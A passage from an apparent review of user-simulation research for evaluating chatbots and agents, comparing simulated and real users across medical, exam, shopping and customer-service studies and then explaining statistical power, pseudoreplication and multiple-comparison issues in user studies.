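The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the New York Times that the company had since retired the tested model, and that its current models answered health questions much better and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own claims, but follow-up questions would address one of the main failures in the transcripts. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear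 whether the people using them would do better.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on 60 written cases from a different study. With that study's exact prompts, 81.8% of the answers fell within the accepted range. When the researchers made the wording more natural, the models tended to underestimate the urgency of cases with few details and to overestimate it when the description included objective signs of illness. Newer models may therefore still give poor advice when a user leaves out details.

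Another criticism is that the illnesses were invented. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people might ask about their own health differently. Someone with a real stomach ache can say exactly where it hurts, even if the scenario leaves it out. But a real patient may be frightened, or may not notice a symptom that the scenario spells out. The trial could therefore have made the task either harder or easier than in real life.

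People can also leave out information when they are not role-playing. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyzed a collection of real health conversations with chatbots and found that users may unintentionally omit context, which can lead to misleading answers.

### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found similar problems outside medicine. The researchers took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers often use to compare language models. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

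Some participants, also chosen at random, had to try each question themselves before they could ask the chatbot. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b when the models answered alone. When people worked with the models, the lead fell to 9 points, or to 5 points if people had first tried the question themselves. GPT-4o did better alone than with people on 57% of questions and worse on 15%, while Llama-3.1-8b did better alone on 39% and worse on 44%. Working with people therefore lowered the stronger model's scores more.

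Part of the explanation is that people often asked something other than the exam question. Chang and colleagues examined conversations where the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 69%, the person's first real request was not a close copy of the question, and many people left out information needed to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8b made more mistakes for people to notice and correct.

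The researchers then trained a user simulator on the conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The simulator receives a question, writes the opening message, and continues the conversation until it chooses an answer. The next table compares its accuracy on each test question with that of real people, and also includes the accuracy of the model alone.

| Used to predict people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama-3.1-8b |
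|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Before training, the simulated user produced lower correlations than testing the model alone. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how often they would succeed. Training raised the correlation by 0.22 with GPT-4o and 0.26 with Llama-3.1-8b. With Llama-3.1-8b, however, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than the one from testing the model alone, and with 124 test questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

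The trained simulator was tested on new questions, but with the same subjects and the same two chatbots as in training. A developer would usually want to test a new chatbot, and the simulator might not predict how people would use it. The correlations also compare questions within each chatbot, so they do not show whether the simulator would reproduce the smaller gap between the two chatbots.

### Improvements that people did not clearly notice

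Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels. Developers usually test it in language models with short stories and multiple-choice questions. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four methods that raise scores on such tests also improve conversations. Two of the methods prompt the model, one to anticipate and reflect and the other to take the user's perspective. The other two train the model further.

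In simulated tests based on ChatBench, none of the methods significantly improved overall accuracy. GPT-4o scored 83.2% without them and 82.6% to 83.4% with them. The methods did better in simulated emotional support and counseling. On one counseling benchmark, both prompting methods significantly raised GPT-4o's overall rating, from 7.37 to 7.58.

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people to discuss problems such as academic pressure or a job crisis. Each chose a topic that mattered to them and had a three-round conversation. In every round, they ranked anonymous replies from several versions of either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

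For GPT-4o, the average ranks (1 is best) were 2.43 for perspective-taking, 2.48 for the other prompt, 2.53 for the unmodified model and 2.56 for the trained version. These differences were not significant (p = .52), nor were those for Llama-3.1-8B (p = .94). The participants also hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

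The perspective-taking prompt had the best average rank with both models and was also among the best methods on the counseling benchmark. The results are therefore compatible with a real but small improvement, which could easily go undetected in a study with about 50 people per model. The study also could not detect a benefit that builds up over a conversation, because each conversation continued from the best-ranked reply and could therefore contain replies from several versions.

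Gong and colleagues' human study covered only emotional support. They left out mathematics, coding and similar tasks because they considered established simulations reliable enough for these. ChatBench gives reason to doubt this, since even its trained simulator predicted people's accuracy on individual questions only moderately well.

### Shoppers and their digital twins

If simulated users are too alike, a developer could try to model each person separately. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for 40 people who used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Each person did two tasks, such as finding a monitor under $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers then gave a language model a description of each person's background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine, and had the resulting "digital twin" do the same tasks on the real website.

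Sun and colleagues report that the twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. But everyone in the study chose a product, so a program that always bought something would have scored 1. The result therefore does not show that a twin can predict who will buy.

The twins and their human counterparts chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases, or one of the 80 sessions. They sent about the same number of messages, but the twins explored more:

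| Average per session | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Total length of messages, in characters | 120 | 218 |

The sequences of actions were also very different, with an average similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, nobody repeated a task, so it is unclear how closely a person's second attempt would match their first, and even a perfect twin might often pick a different monitor.

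People and twins gave similar ratings for Rufus's helpfulness, coherence and trustworthiness. People were significantly more satisfied than twins with the product they chose (4.5 versus 3.97 out of 5). The groups also differed significantly in their preference for Rufus over ordinary search, but the paper is inconsistent about which group preferred it more.

The participants and the twins differed more clearly in their written comments. Some participants complained that Rufus got their gender wrong or showed too few products at once. The twins rarely complained and mostly praised its efficiency, so a developer who read only the twins' comments could have missed these problems.

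### Random assignment and role-play

The medical trial and ChatBench had hundreds of participants and assigned them to chatbots at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from one chatbot getting more capable users. The medical trial also had a control group, which allowed a comparison between chatbots and what people already do. Tests that only compare agents with each other leave this out.

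The Oxford Internet Institute, where Bean works, compares this kind of testing to clinical trials of new medicines, which usually test whether patients with an illness get better. Participants in this trial were asked to imagine being ill. The ChatBench participants answered assigned questions, and the shoppers added products to a cart without paying for them. Only the emotional support study let people choose a topic that mattered to them.

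Participants in every group of a trial are playing a role, so random assignment does not remove the effects of role-play. If role-play makes people less careful, for example, it could lower all the scores or change the differences between chatbots. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's lead was 5 points instead of 9 when people tried a question first. The measured difference between two chatbots may therefore depend on how closely a trial matches the way people would use them on their own.

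## Attempts to make language-model users more realistic

Researchers have tried better prompts, profiles of real users and further training to make simulated users less uniformly polite and forthcoming. These changes can make a simulator's messages read more like a person's without making the agent's score more accurate. A change that helps with one set of people, tasks and agents may fail with another.

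### Telling the model to behave like a person

The easiest way to make a simulated user more realistic is to change its prompt. Zhou and colleagues used their τ-bench findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5-mini, which played the customer. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on the same 50 tasks.

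| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

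The persona prompt made the simulated users more like humans in their politeness and in how early they gave details. But they expressed uncertainty nearly twice as often, when the earlier rate had been about right, and they showed less emotion even though they were prompted to show frustration.

Two of the index's six parts explain most of its fall. The score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, taking 3.9 points off the index, and the higher calibration error took off another 1.8. The drop in the reaction score is weak evidence because emotional words are rare. If each conversation has about six customer messages, the drop from 1.3% to 0.7% is a difference of two messages. The calibration error matters more to a developer because it concerns the agent's success rate, but 50 tasks are few for measuring it. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment small and do not conclude that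 prompting can't work.

### Profiles of individual users

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulated users from profiles of individual people. It collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. The people sought help with a math problem or a document such as an email, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o read each conversation and extracted a profile of the person's knowledge or preferences, writing style and way of interacting, such as how often they asked for clarification. GPT-4o then used the profile to play that person on the same task, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the assistant.

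Dou and colleagues measured agreement with people by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For their main result, they split each assistant's conversations by problem difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups. A developer choosing an assistant needs the ranking of the nine assistants themselves, which the paper reports in an appendix. "Best profile" means the kind of profile that agreed best with people across the 27 groups.

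| Agreement on the quality of the interaction | Math, no profile | Math, best profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation, 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Pairs of assistants in the wrong order, out of 36 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 13 |

The last row is calculated from another published measure, Kendall's $\tau$. Nine assistants form 36 pairs, and if the simulator and people order $d$ of those pairs differently, $\tau = 1 - 2d/36$.

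In math tutoring, the simulator without a profile already ranked the assistants almost as people did. Adding the profile made the ranking slightly worse, so the gain across the 27 groups must have come from something else, possibly from better predicting how ratings vary with problem difficulty.

In document writing, 13 pairs in the wrong order is not much better than the average of 18 expected from random guessing. However, there was little order to reproduce, because people's average ratings for seven of the nine assistants fell between 8.45 and 8.82. The result was more encouraging for ratings of the finished documents, where the profile raised the rank correlation across the nine assistants from 0.57 to 0.90.

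Much simpler information sometimes worked as well as a profile. When the document simulator received only the range of the person's message lengths, its correlations for interaction quality were 0.71 across the groups and 0.37 across the assistants, nearly the same as with the full profile.

The most human-looking messages did not give the best predictions. In math, a GPT-4o judge had the most trouble telling simulated users from real ones when the simulator had a profile of the person's writing style and message length. The judge's accuracy was then within about 5 points of chance, but the correlation across the groups was 0.63. With the interaction profile, the correlation was 0.77, although the judge's accuracy was 15 points from chance.

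These correlations probably overstate how well profiles would work with a new assistant, because each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator then replayed. If a bad assistant frustrated someone, the profile could include that frustration, which could help the simulator predict the rating. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversation to build profiles from.

Dou and colleagues also used their best simulators, with a fixed set of profiles, to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5. This is closer to how a developer would use the simulators, but nobody collected human ratings of the new assistants to check the ranking. One older assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, came 17th of 18 for interaction quality in document writing. People had rated it second of nine, narrowly above GPT-4o.

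### Habits copied from real chats

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT. It used GPT-4o to turn each user's habits into commands, such as an instruction to write "hmm" when hesitating, with quoted examples to show the simulator how strongly to express each habit.

Zhu and colleagues want the profiles to correct two faults. The first, which they call the "Formalism Ceiling", is a language model's tendency to write polished, complete sentences whatever character it is playing. The second, "Directive Amplification", is the tendency to turn a brief instruction about mood into a caricature. The same instruction can produce very different customers depending on the model. When the prompt described the customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70B added stage directions about sobbing,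 while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was really upset.

In a test of the profiles on 600 simulated WildChat conversations, GPT-4o judged whether each simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. In the other four respects, which mostly concern manner, the average rose from 7% to 33%. It is hard to tell how good 33% is without knowing how often the judge would match two real conversations by the same person.

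The researchers removed any quotation that came from the conversation under test but kept the commands, which GPT-4o had written after reading the person's whole history, including that conversation. Only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from other conversations, so most profiles were not tested on new material.

Zhu and colleagues then gave randomly chosen profiles to six simulators in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's average success rate fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. They attribute the drop to realistic communication. A drop is plausible, since agents usually do better with simulated customers than with people. But no people talked to this agent, so the lower rates may be no closer to its success rate with real customers.

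The average falls are also smaller than the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the test with different random profiles, a simulator's results varied by an average of 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 points on shop tasks. The largest single fall, 15.5 points on shop tasks, was for gpt-oss-20b, which Zhu and colleagues say ignores the message containing the profile. Without that model, the average fall would be 1.1 points on shop tasks but 5.3 on airline tasks.

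The simulator caused some of the added failures by departing from its instructions. In one airline task, the customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without canceling. A simulator given a hesitant person's profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt. A real customer may well give in that easily, but the task's instructions ruled it out.

### Models trained to write as users

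Developers usually train language models to be assistants, which may be poor preparation for playing the person who needs help. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) report in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. They instead trained models, including UserLM-8B, to write the user's side of a conversation. With these simulated users, GPT-4o's performance on coding and math conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The drop could mean that the simulated users were realistically vague, or that they left out things a real person would have mentioned. Only a comparison with people on the same tasks can distinguish these explanations.

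On τ-bench, where Zhou and colleagues had such a comparison, all four specialized models scored lower on the index than the best general-purpose model (76.0) and people (92.7). CoSER-8B scored 67.2, UserLM-8B 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9.

All four models are small and follow instructions poorly, but their size does not fully explain this. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 69.5, higher than any of them. HumanLike-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its calibration error was 0.220, compared with 0.125 for the original. Training a model to sound human may therefore have made it worse at following the customer's instructions.

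None of the four simulators was trained on data from people doing these τ-bench tasks. Zhou and colleagues kept their human conversations out of training so they could use them for testing. Training on data from people doing the same kind of task did improve ChatBench's simulator, though it was not tested with new chatbots.

### Twenty-four simulators and the range of real behavior

A simulator can match the average user while leaving out most kinds of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared how often different kinds of behavior occur. Their method has three steps:

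1. A simulator receives the goal of a real WildChat user and pursues it in a new conversation with an assistant. The researchers did this for 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations.
2. A language model describes how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant.
3. A program sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior and compares the share of real conversations in each cluster, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q(c)$.

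The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M(c) = \frac{P(c)+Q(c)}{2}$$

The measure of difference is 0 if real and simulated users are distributed identically across the clusters, and about 0.69 if no cluster contains both. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing, about what chance would produce with samples of this size. Among the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users in coding, at 0.246. It scored 0.466 in writing, and GPT-5.4 was similar on both tasks. Recent general-purpose models therefore still behave very differently from people, especially when asking for help with writing.

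Part of this gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, and people respond differently to different assistants. The comparison between two groups of real users does not include this difference.

A good realism score on one task does not guarantee a good score on another. HumanLM-opinion had the lowest τ-bench index of the four specialized models but scored 0.247 in coding, almost matching the best model. UserLM-8B came closest to real users in writing, at 0.411, but it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data. Simulators can ask in their own way when given a WildChat goal, but must follow detailed instructions when playing a τ-bench customer.

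Mehri and colleagues checked the clusters by showing 15 participants sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This supports the clustering but does not show that the descriptions were accurate, because the participants did not read the conversations.

The clusters also show that in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse, businesslike orders that real users give and produced too many greetings and thanks. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226 in coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 in writing. Mixing helps only if the two models have different faults. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to the similar gemma-4-31B-it increased the divergence. The study compares only behavior, so it does not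 show whether a mixture would predict an assistant's success with people more accurately.

### A test with a deliberately bad agent

Developers need simulated users mainly to test new agents, so a simulator should react plausibly to an agent unlike any in its training data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test of this at Google. Paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two agents, chosen at random without their knowledge. One agent was helpful, while the other misread keywords and used a search tool that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The participants held more than 4,000 conversations and afterwards reported their satisfaction and frustration for every turn.

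The researchers compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. One used only a prompt, another was also given examples of similar human conversations, and the third was trained on human conversations. In the main test, the human data given to the latter two included only conversations with the helpful agent, and the simulators then talked to the bad one. Both expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people had. The simulator with only a prompt mostly stayed polite and patient. Even so, a program trained to tell real from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones.

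This is stronger evidence than a match with old conversations, because the agent was new to the simulators. But the task and the pool of participants stayed the same, and the bad agent was designed to be bad. A developer usually has to choose between two agents that both work fairly well. To guide that choice, the simulated difference in satisfaction would need to be about as large as the human one, but Meshi and Goldman describe only the direction of the change. They also leave open how realistic a simulator has to be before an agent trained with it serves real shoppers better.

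## Sample size and statistical power in user studies

In many of the human comparisons so far, the difference was not statistically significant. In a study with 10 or 16 participants, this can easily happen even if one agent is much better than the other. Such a result counts against a simulation only if the study was large enough to detect the difference the simulation predicted.

### Effect size, power and the two types of error

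A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that two agents are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below .05. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, distinguish two errors that such a test can make:

- A Type I error is a false alarm. The agents are equally good, but the test finds a difference.
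- A Type II error is a miss. The agents differ, but the test finds no significant difference.

The .05 threshold limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the agents are equally good. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. The usual target is 80%, a convention proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen.

Power depends mainly on the number of participants and the effect size $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. If each person uses only one agent (a between-subjects design), this is the standard deviation of scores within a group. If each person uses both agents (a within-subjects design), it is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. Suppose a Minecraft helper saves players 66 actions on average, as AssistanceZero did for the simulated builder, and the savings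 have a standard deviation of 132. Then $d$ = 66/132 = 0.5, which is a medium effect by Cohen's guidelines (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large).

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of people is:

$$n_{\text{per group}} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}, \qquad n_{\text{within}} \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2}$$

The 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. An estimate is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant. The between-subjects figure is twice as large because both groups' averages are uncertain.

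These formulas treat the standard deviation as known, but researchers must estimate it from the same small sample. Adding one person per group in a between-subjects study, or two people in a within-subjects study, corrects for this almost exactly.

| Effect size | Per group | Per group, corrected | Within subjects | Within subjects, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 394 | 197 | 199 |
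| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 26 | 13 | 15 |

Researchers can also start from the sample size and calculate the smallest effect they could detect. *Reporting Power Analyses*, a teaching guide, calls this a sensitivity power analysis. With twenty people per group, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.89, or 0.91 with the correction. With sixteen people in a within-subjects design, the same number as in the Minecraft study, it is about 0.70, or 0.75 with the correction. Laidlaw and colleagues used a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer people but cannot show that a helper makes things worse.

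Within-subjects designs do not always reduce the number of participants as much as the formulas suggest. Bartlett and colleagues give an example with $d$ = 0.46, which needs 152 people in two groups but only 40 if everyone tries both conditions. The figure of 40 assumes that the differences between each person's two scores vary as much as the scores themselves, which is true only if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the differences is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $r$ is their correlation. If $r$ is 0.8, because skilled players do well with any agent, 17 people are enough. If $r$ is 0, meaning that a person's score with one agent does not help predict their score with the other, the study needs about 76.

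### Success rates, and the cost of proving a reversal

For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent conversations per condition is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 77.8% of the time with the most favorable simulator. A study needs about 157 conversations per condition to tell these rates apart. This one had 495 human conversations, so it was large enough for the comparison.

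Comparing agents with each other can take many more human conversations. In the earlier invented example, agents A and B succeed with 80% and 60% of simulated users. Simulated conversations are cheap, so we assume the developer has run enough to know these rates exactly. The next table shows how many human conversations would give an 80% chance of demonstrating each kind of disagreement.

| True rates with people | What the study has to show | Human conversations |
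|---|---|---|
| A 65%, B 45% (level error) | A's rate is not 80% | 80, with A only |
| A 66%, B 60% (shrinkage) | A's lead is not 20 points | 186 per agent |
| A 66%, B 60% (shrinkage) | A is still ahead | 1,013 per agent |
| A 55%, B 62% (reversal) | A's lead is not 20 points | 52 per agent |
| A 55%, B 62% (reversal) | B is ahead | 774 per agent |

A fairly small study can thus show that the simulated gap is wrong. If the real gap is small, showing which agent people do better with is much harder, because the study has to distinguish that gap from zero.

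A developer who uses the simulated gap to plan the human study can therefore recruit far too few people. Detecting a 20-point lead takes 79 conversations per agent. If the lead is only 6 points with real people, a study of that size has about a 12% chance of detecting it. The developer might then conclude that the agents are equally good with people, when A is still ahead by a margin too small for the study to detect.

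### Why many episodes from one person are not many people

The formula for success rates assumes that the conversations are independent. Two conversations with the same person usually are not, because someone who writes vaguely in one will probably write vaguely in the next. Analyzing repeated measurements from one person as though they came from different people is called pseudoreplication.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person has $m$ conversations in one condition, the required number of conversations rises by a factor called the design effect:

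$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four conversations per person and $\rho$ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. This raises the required number of conversations per condition from 157 to about 252, from 63 people.

| Conversations per person | Design effect | Conversations per condition | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 157 | 157 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 252 | 63 |
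| 20 | 4.8 | 755 | 38 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 3,273 | 33 |

Having each person hold a few conversations reduces the number of people a study needs, but further conversations soon add little. No matter how many conversations one person has, together they give no more information than $1/\rho$ independent conversations, which here is five.

The 2019 Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues treats repeated games by the same person as independent observations. It reports the effect of the agent as F(2,224) = 6.49, where 224 is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations available for estimating random variation. With 60 people in three groups, it should be 60 − 3 = 57. The analysis has 224 because it counts each person's games in the five kitchens separately. It adjusts for the kitchen and the "player index", apparently which of the two cooks the person controlled,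 but neither variable identifies the person. The second analysis in the appendix, which adds back uncooperative games, has 250 error degrees of freedom for the same reason.

Treating each game as if it came from a different person overstates the precision of the agents' average scores, though it does not change the averages themselves. The main analysis probably included about 230 games, or just under four per person. Dividing F by the design effect gives a rough correction. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, F falls to about 4.1 and p rises from .002 to about .02. With a correlation of 0.5, F falls to about 2.7 and p rises to about .08, so the result is no longer significant. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how consistent each person's scores were across kitchens.

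Simulated tests can have an extreme version of this problem, because a thousand episodes with one simulated human resemble a thousand games with the same person. They give a precise average for that partner but don't show how much the result would vary with others. With 10,000 episodes per agent, a test would detect an effect of 0.04, which few users would notice. Bartlett and colleagues warn about such "overpowered" studies in online research, where a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. They recommend always reporting the effect size and discussing whether it matters.

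### Random effects for people and training runs

A mixed-effects model accounts for repeated measurements directly. Let $y$ be the score when person $i$ plays with trained copy $j$ of an agent:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 for one training method and 0 for the other, so $\beta_1$ is the difference between the methods. The random effects $u_i$ and $v_j$ are how far person $i$ and copy $j$ usually score above or below average, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between games. The model estimates how much people vary and uses this to calculate the uncertainty in $\beta_1$. If different people do better with different agents, the model also needs a random effect for each person's response to the agent.

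The effect for copies is necessary because training the same agent twice, with different random numbers (or "seeds"), can produce two different players. Suppose scores vary by 20 points between people and by 10 points between training runs, both measured as standard deviations. If 40 people play one game each with a single copy of each agent, the standard error of the difference between the methods is

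$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{20^2}{40} + \frac{10^2}{1}\right)} \approx 14.8 \text{ points}$$

Recruiting 400 people per agent would lower it only to 14.2, while dividing the original 40 people among five copies of each agent would lower it to 7.7.

Researchers who claim that their training method is better need to test several separately trained copies of an agent, but a developer who plans to release one particular copy can test that one alone, because it is the only one users will meet. Carroll and colleagues trained each learned agent five times. Their error bars show the variation between training runs in the simulated results, but the variation between participants in the human results for the same agents.

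The same reasoning applies to tasks. If a trial uses ten medical scenarios, a thousand extra participants will make the results for those ten more precise but provide no information about an eleventh. Researchers can add a random effect for the scenario, but they cannot estimate its variance well from only ten scenarios.

### Exaggerated and wrong-signed results

Low power also distorts the significant results that small studies find. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and a study has 20 people per group. The standard error is about 0.32, so an estimate has to be above 0.62 or below −0.62 to be significant. The study has about a 10% chance of a significant result. Any significant estimate is at least three times the size of the true effect, and the average is about 0.76 in size, almost four times the true effect. In about one in 20 significant results, the worse agent appears better. With a true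 effect of 0.5 and 64 people per group, significant estimates are only about 12% too large on average.

Researchers who rank agents by average score alone are more likely to pick the wrong one. In the study with 20 people per group, the worse agent would have the higher average about 26% of the time. If a simulation had ranked the two agents correctly, the user study would appear to reverse that ranking in those cases.

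When a real effect exists, lower power reduces the chance of a significant result, although Bartlett and colleagues write that underpowered studies have a higher chance of one. They are right that these studies are more likely to produce large effects. Low power doesn't change the false-alarm rate, which stays at 5% if the test's assumptions hold, although Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) write in *Small, Medium, Large?* that it makes both types of error more likely. It does increase the share of significant results that are false alarms. If half of all the agent pairs that researchers compare really differ, about 6% of significant results are false alarms at 80% power, but a third are at 10% power.

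### Guessing the effect size in advance

Researchers use an a priori power analysis to calculate the sample size before a study, which requires them to guess the effect size. *Reporting Power Analyses* gives the example of a study of infants and music that aimed for 32 participants. A similar experiment had found an effect size of 0.54, which a sample of 32 would have 84% power to detect.

Bartlett and colleagues describe three ways to guess an effect size, all of them flawed. Published effects tend to be too large because journals prefer significant results. Small pilot studies give estimates that vary widely, so researchers may abandon a good idea after an unlucky pilot or recruit too few people after a lucky one. Cohen's labels are easy to use but may not suit the field. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) found that researchers in human-computer interaction rarely define what they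 mean by a pilot study, whereas other fields have formal guidelines that distinguish it from a feasibility study.

Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020) recommend comparing several possible effect sizes, the smallest being the smallest difference that would matter in practice, instead of relying on one guess. In their tool, *Argus*, researchers enter the expected average for each condition in ordinary units, such as minutes. Argus then simulates the experiment, including practice and fatigue effects, and shows how power changes with the number of participants.

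Researchers can also base their guess of the effect size on a cheaper version of the experiment. In *VID2REAL HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024), 385 people watched videos of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. The robot waited silently, turned its head toward the person, asked for help, or did both. Participants rated its social intelligence after each video. Hauser and colleagues calculated that an in-person study would need 22 people, in two groups, for 95% power to distinguish the robot that did both from the one that waited silently. Distinguishing head movement from speech would take 6,902 people.

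Hauser and colleagues then had 26 people meet the real robot, 13 for each of the two behaviors. The difference in ratings was just significant (p = .047), and they conclude that their calculated sample size was sufficient. But they had planned this between-subjects study using the effect size from a within-subjects study, in which everyone rated all the videos. Their calculation therefore left out the differences between people, which a between-subjects study can't remove.

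The published averages (3.83 and 3.15) and standard deviations (0.66 and 0.78) give an effect size of about 0.93. To detect an effect of that size, a study would need about 62 people for 95% power, and 26 people would give only about 62%. A significant result is quite likely at either level of power, so it is not evidence that the calculation was right. The robot's effect on behavior was much larger. Eleven of 13 people opened the door for the robot that moved its head and spoke, compared with one of 13 for the silent robot (p < .001).

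A developer who takes an effect size from simulated users may also overestimate it, because simulated users often behave more alike than people do. Even if the simulation gets the difference between two agents right, the standard deviation used to calculate the effect size may be too small.

### Several agents and several measures

Each extra comparison between agents adds another chance of a false positive. Four agents form six pairs, and if all the agents are equally good, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The pairwise tests are not fully independent, because each agent appears in three pairs, but the risk is still well above 5%. Nine agents, as in the Overcooked study by Liang and colleagues, form 36 pairs.

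The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Hauser and colleagues compared four robot behaviors in pairs, which makes six tests, so their threshold was .05/6 = .0083. Their comparison of speech alone and speech with head movement had p = .035 for whether viewers would have reacted as the person in the video did. This result would have counted as significant without the correction.

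The correction lowers the threshold from .05 to .0083, so a study needs about 54% more participants to reach 80% power. For an effect size of 0.5, that is about 97 per group instead of 63. Researchers can recruit fewer people by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new agent against the best existing one, and treating the rest as exploratory.

Checking the results repeatedly is a less visible form of multiple testing. Wang and colleagues call it malpractice to add participants until a result becomes significant, and note that researchers are strongly encouraged to register their sample size beforehand. Testing the data five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first p-value below .05 raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

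### Testing whether simulation and people agree

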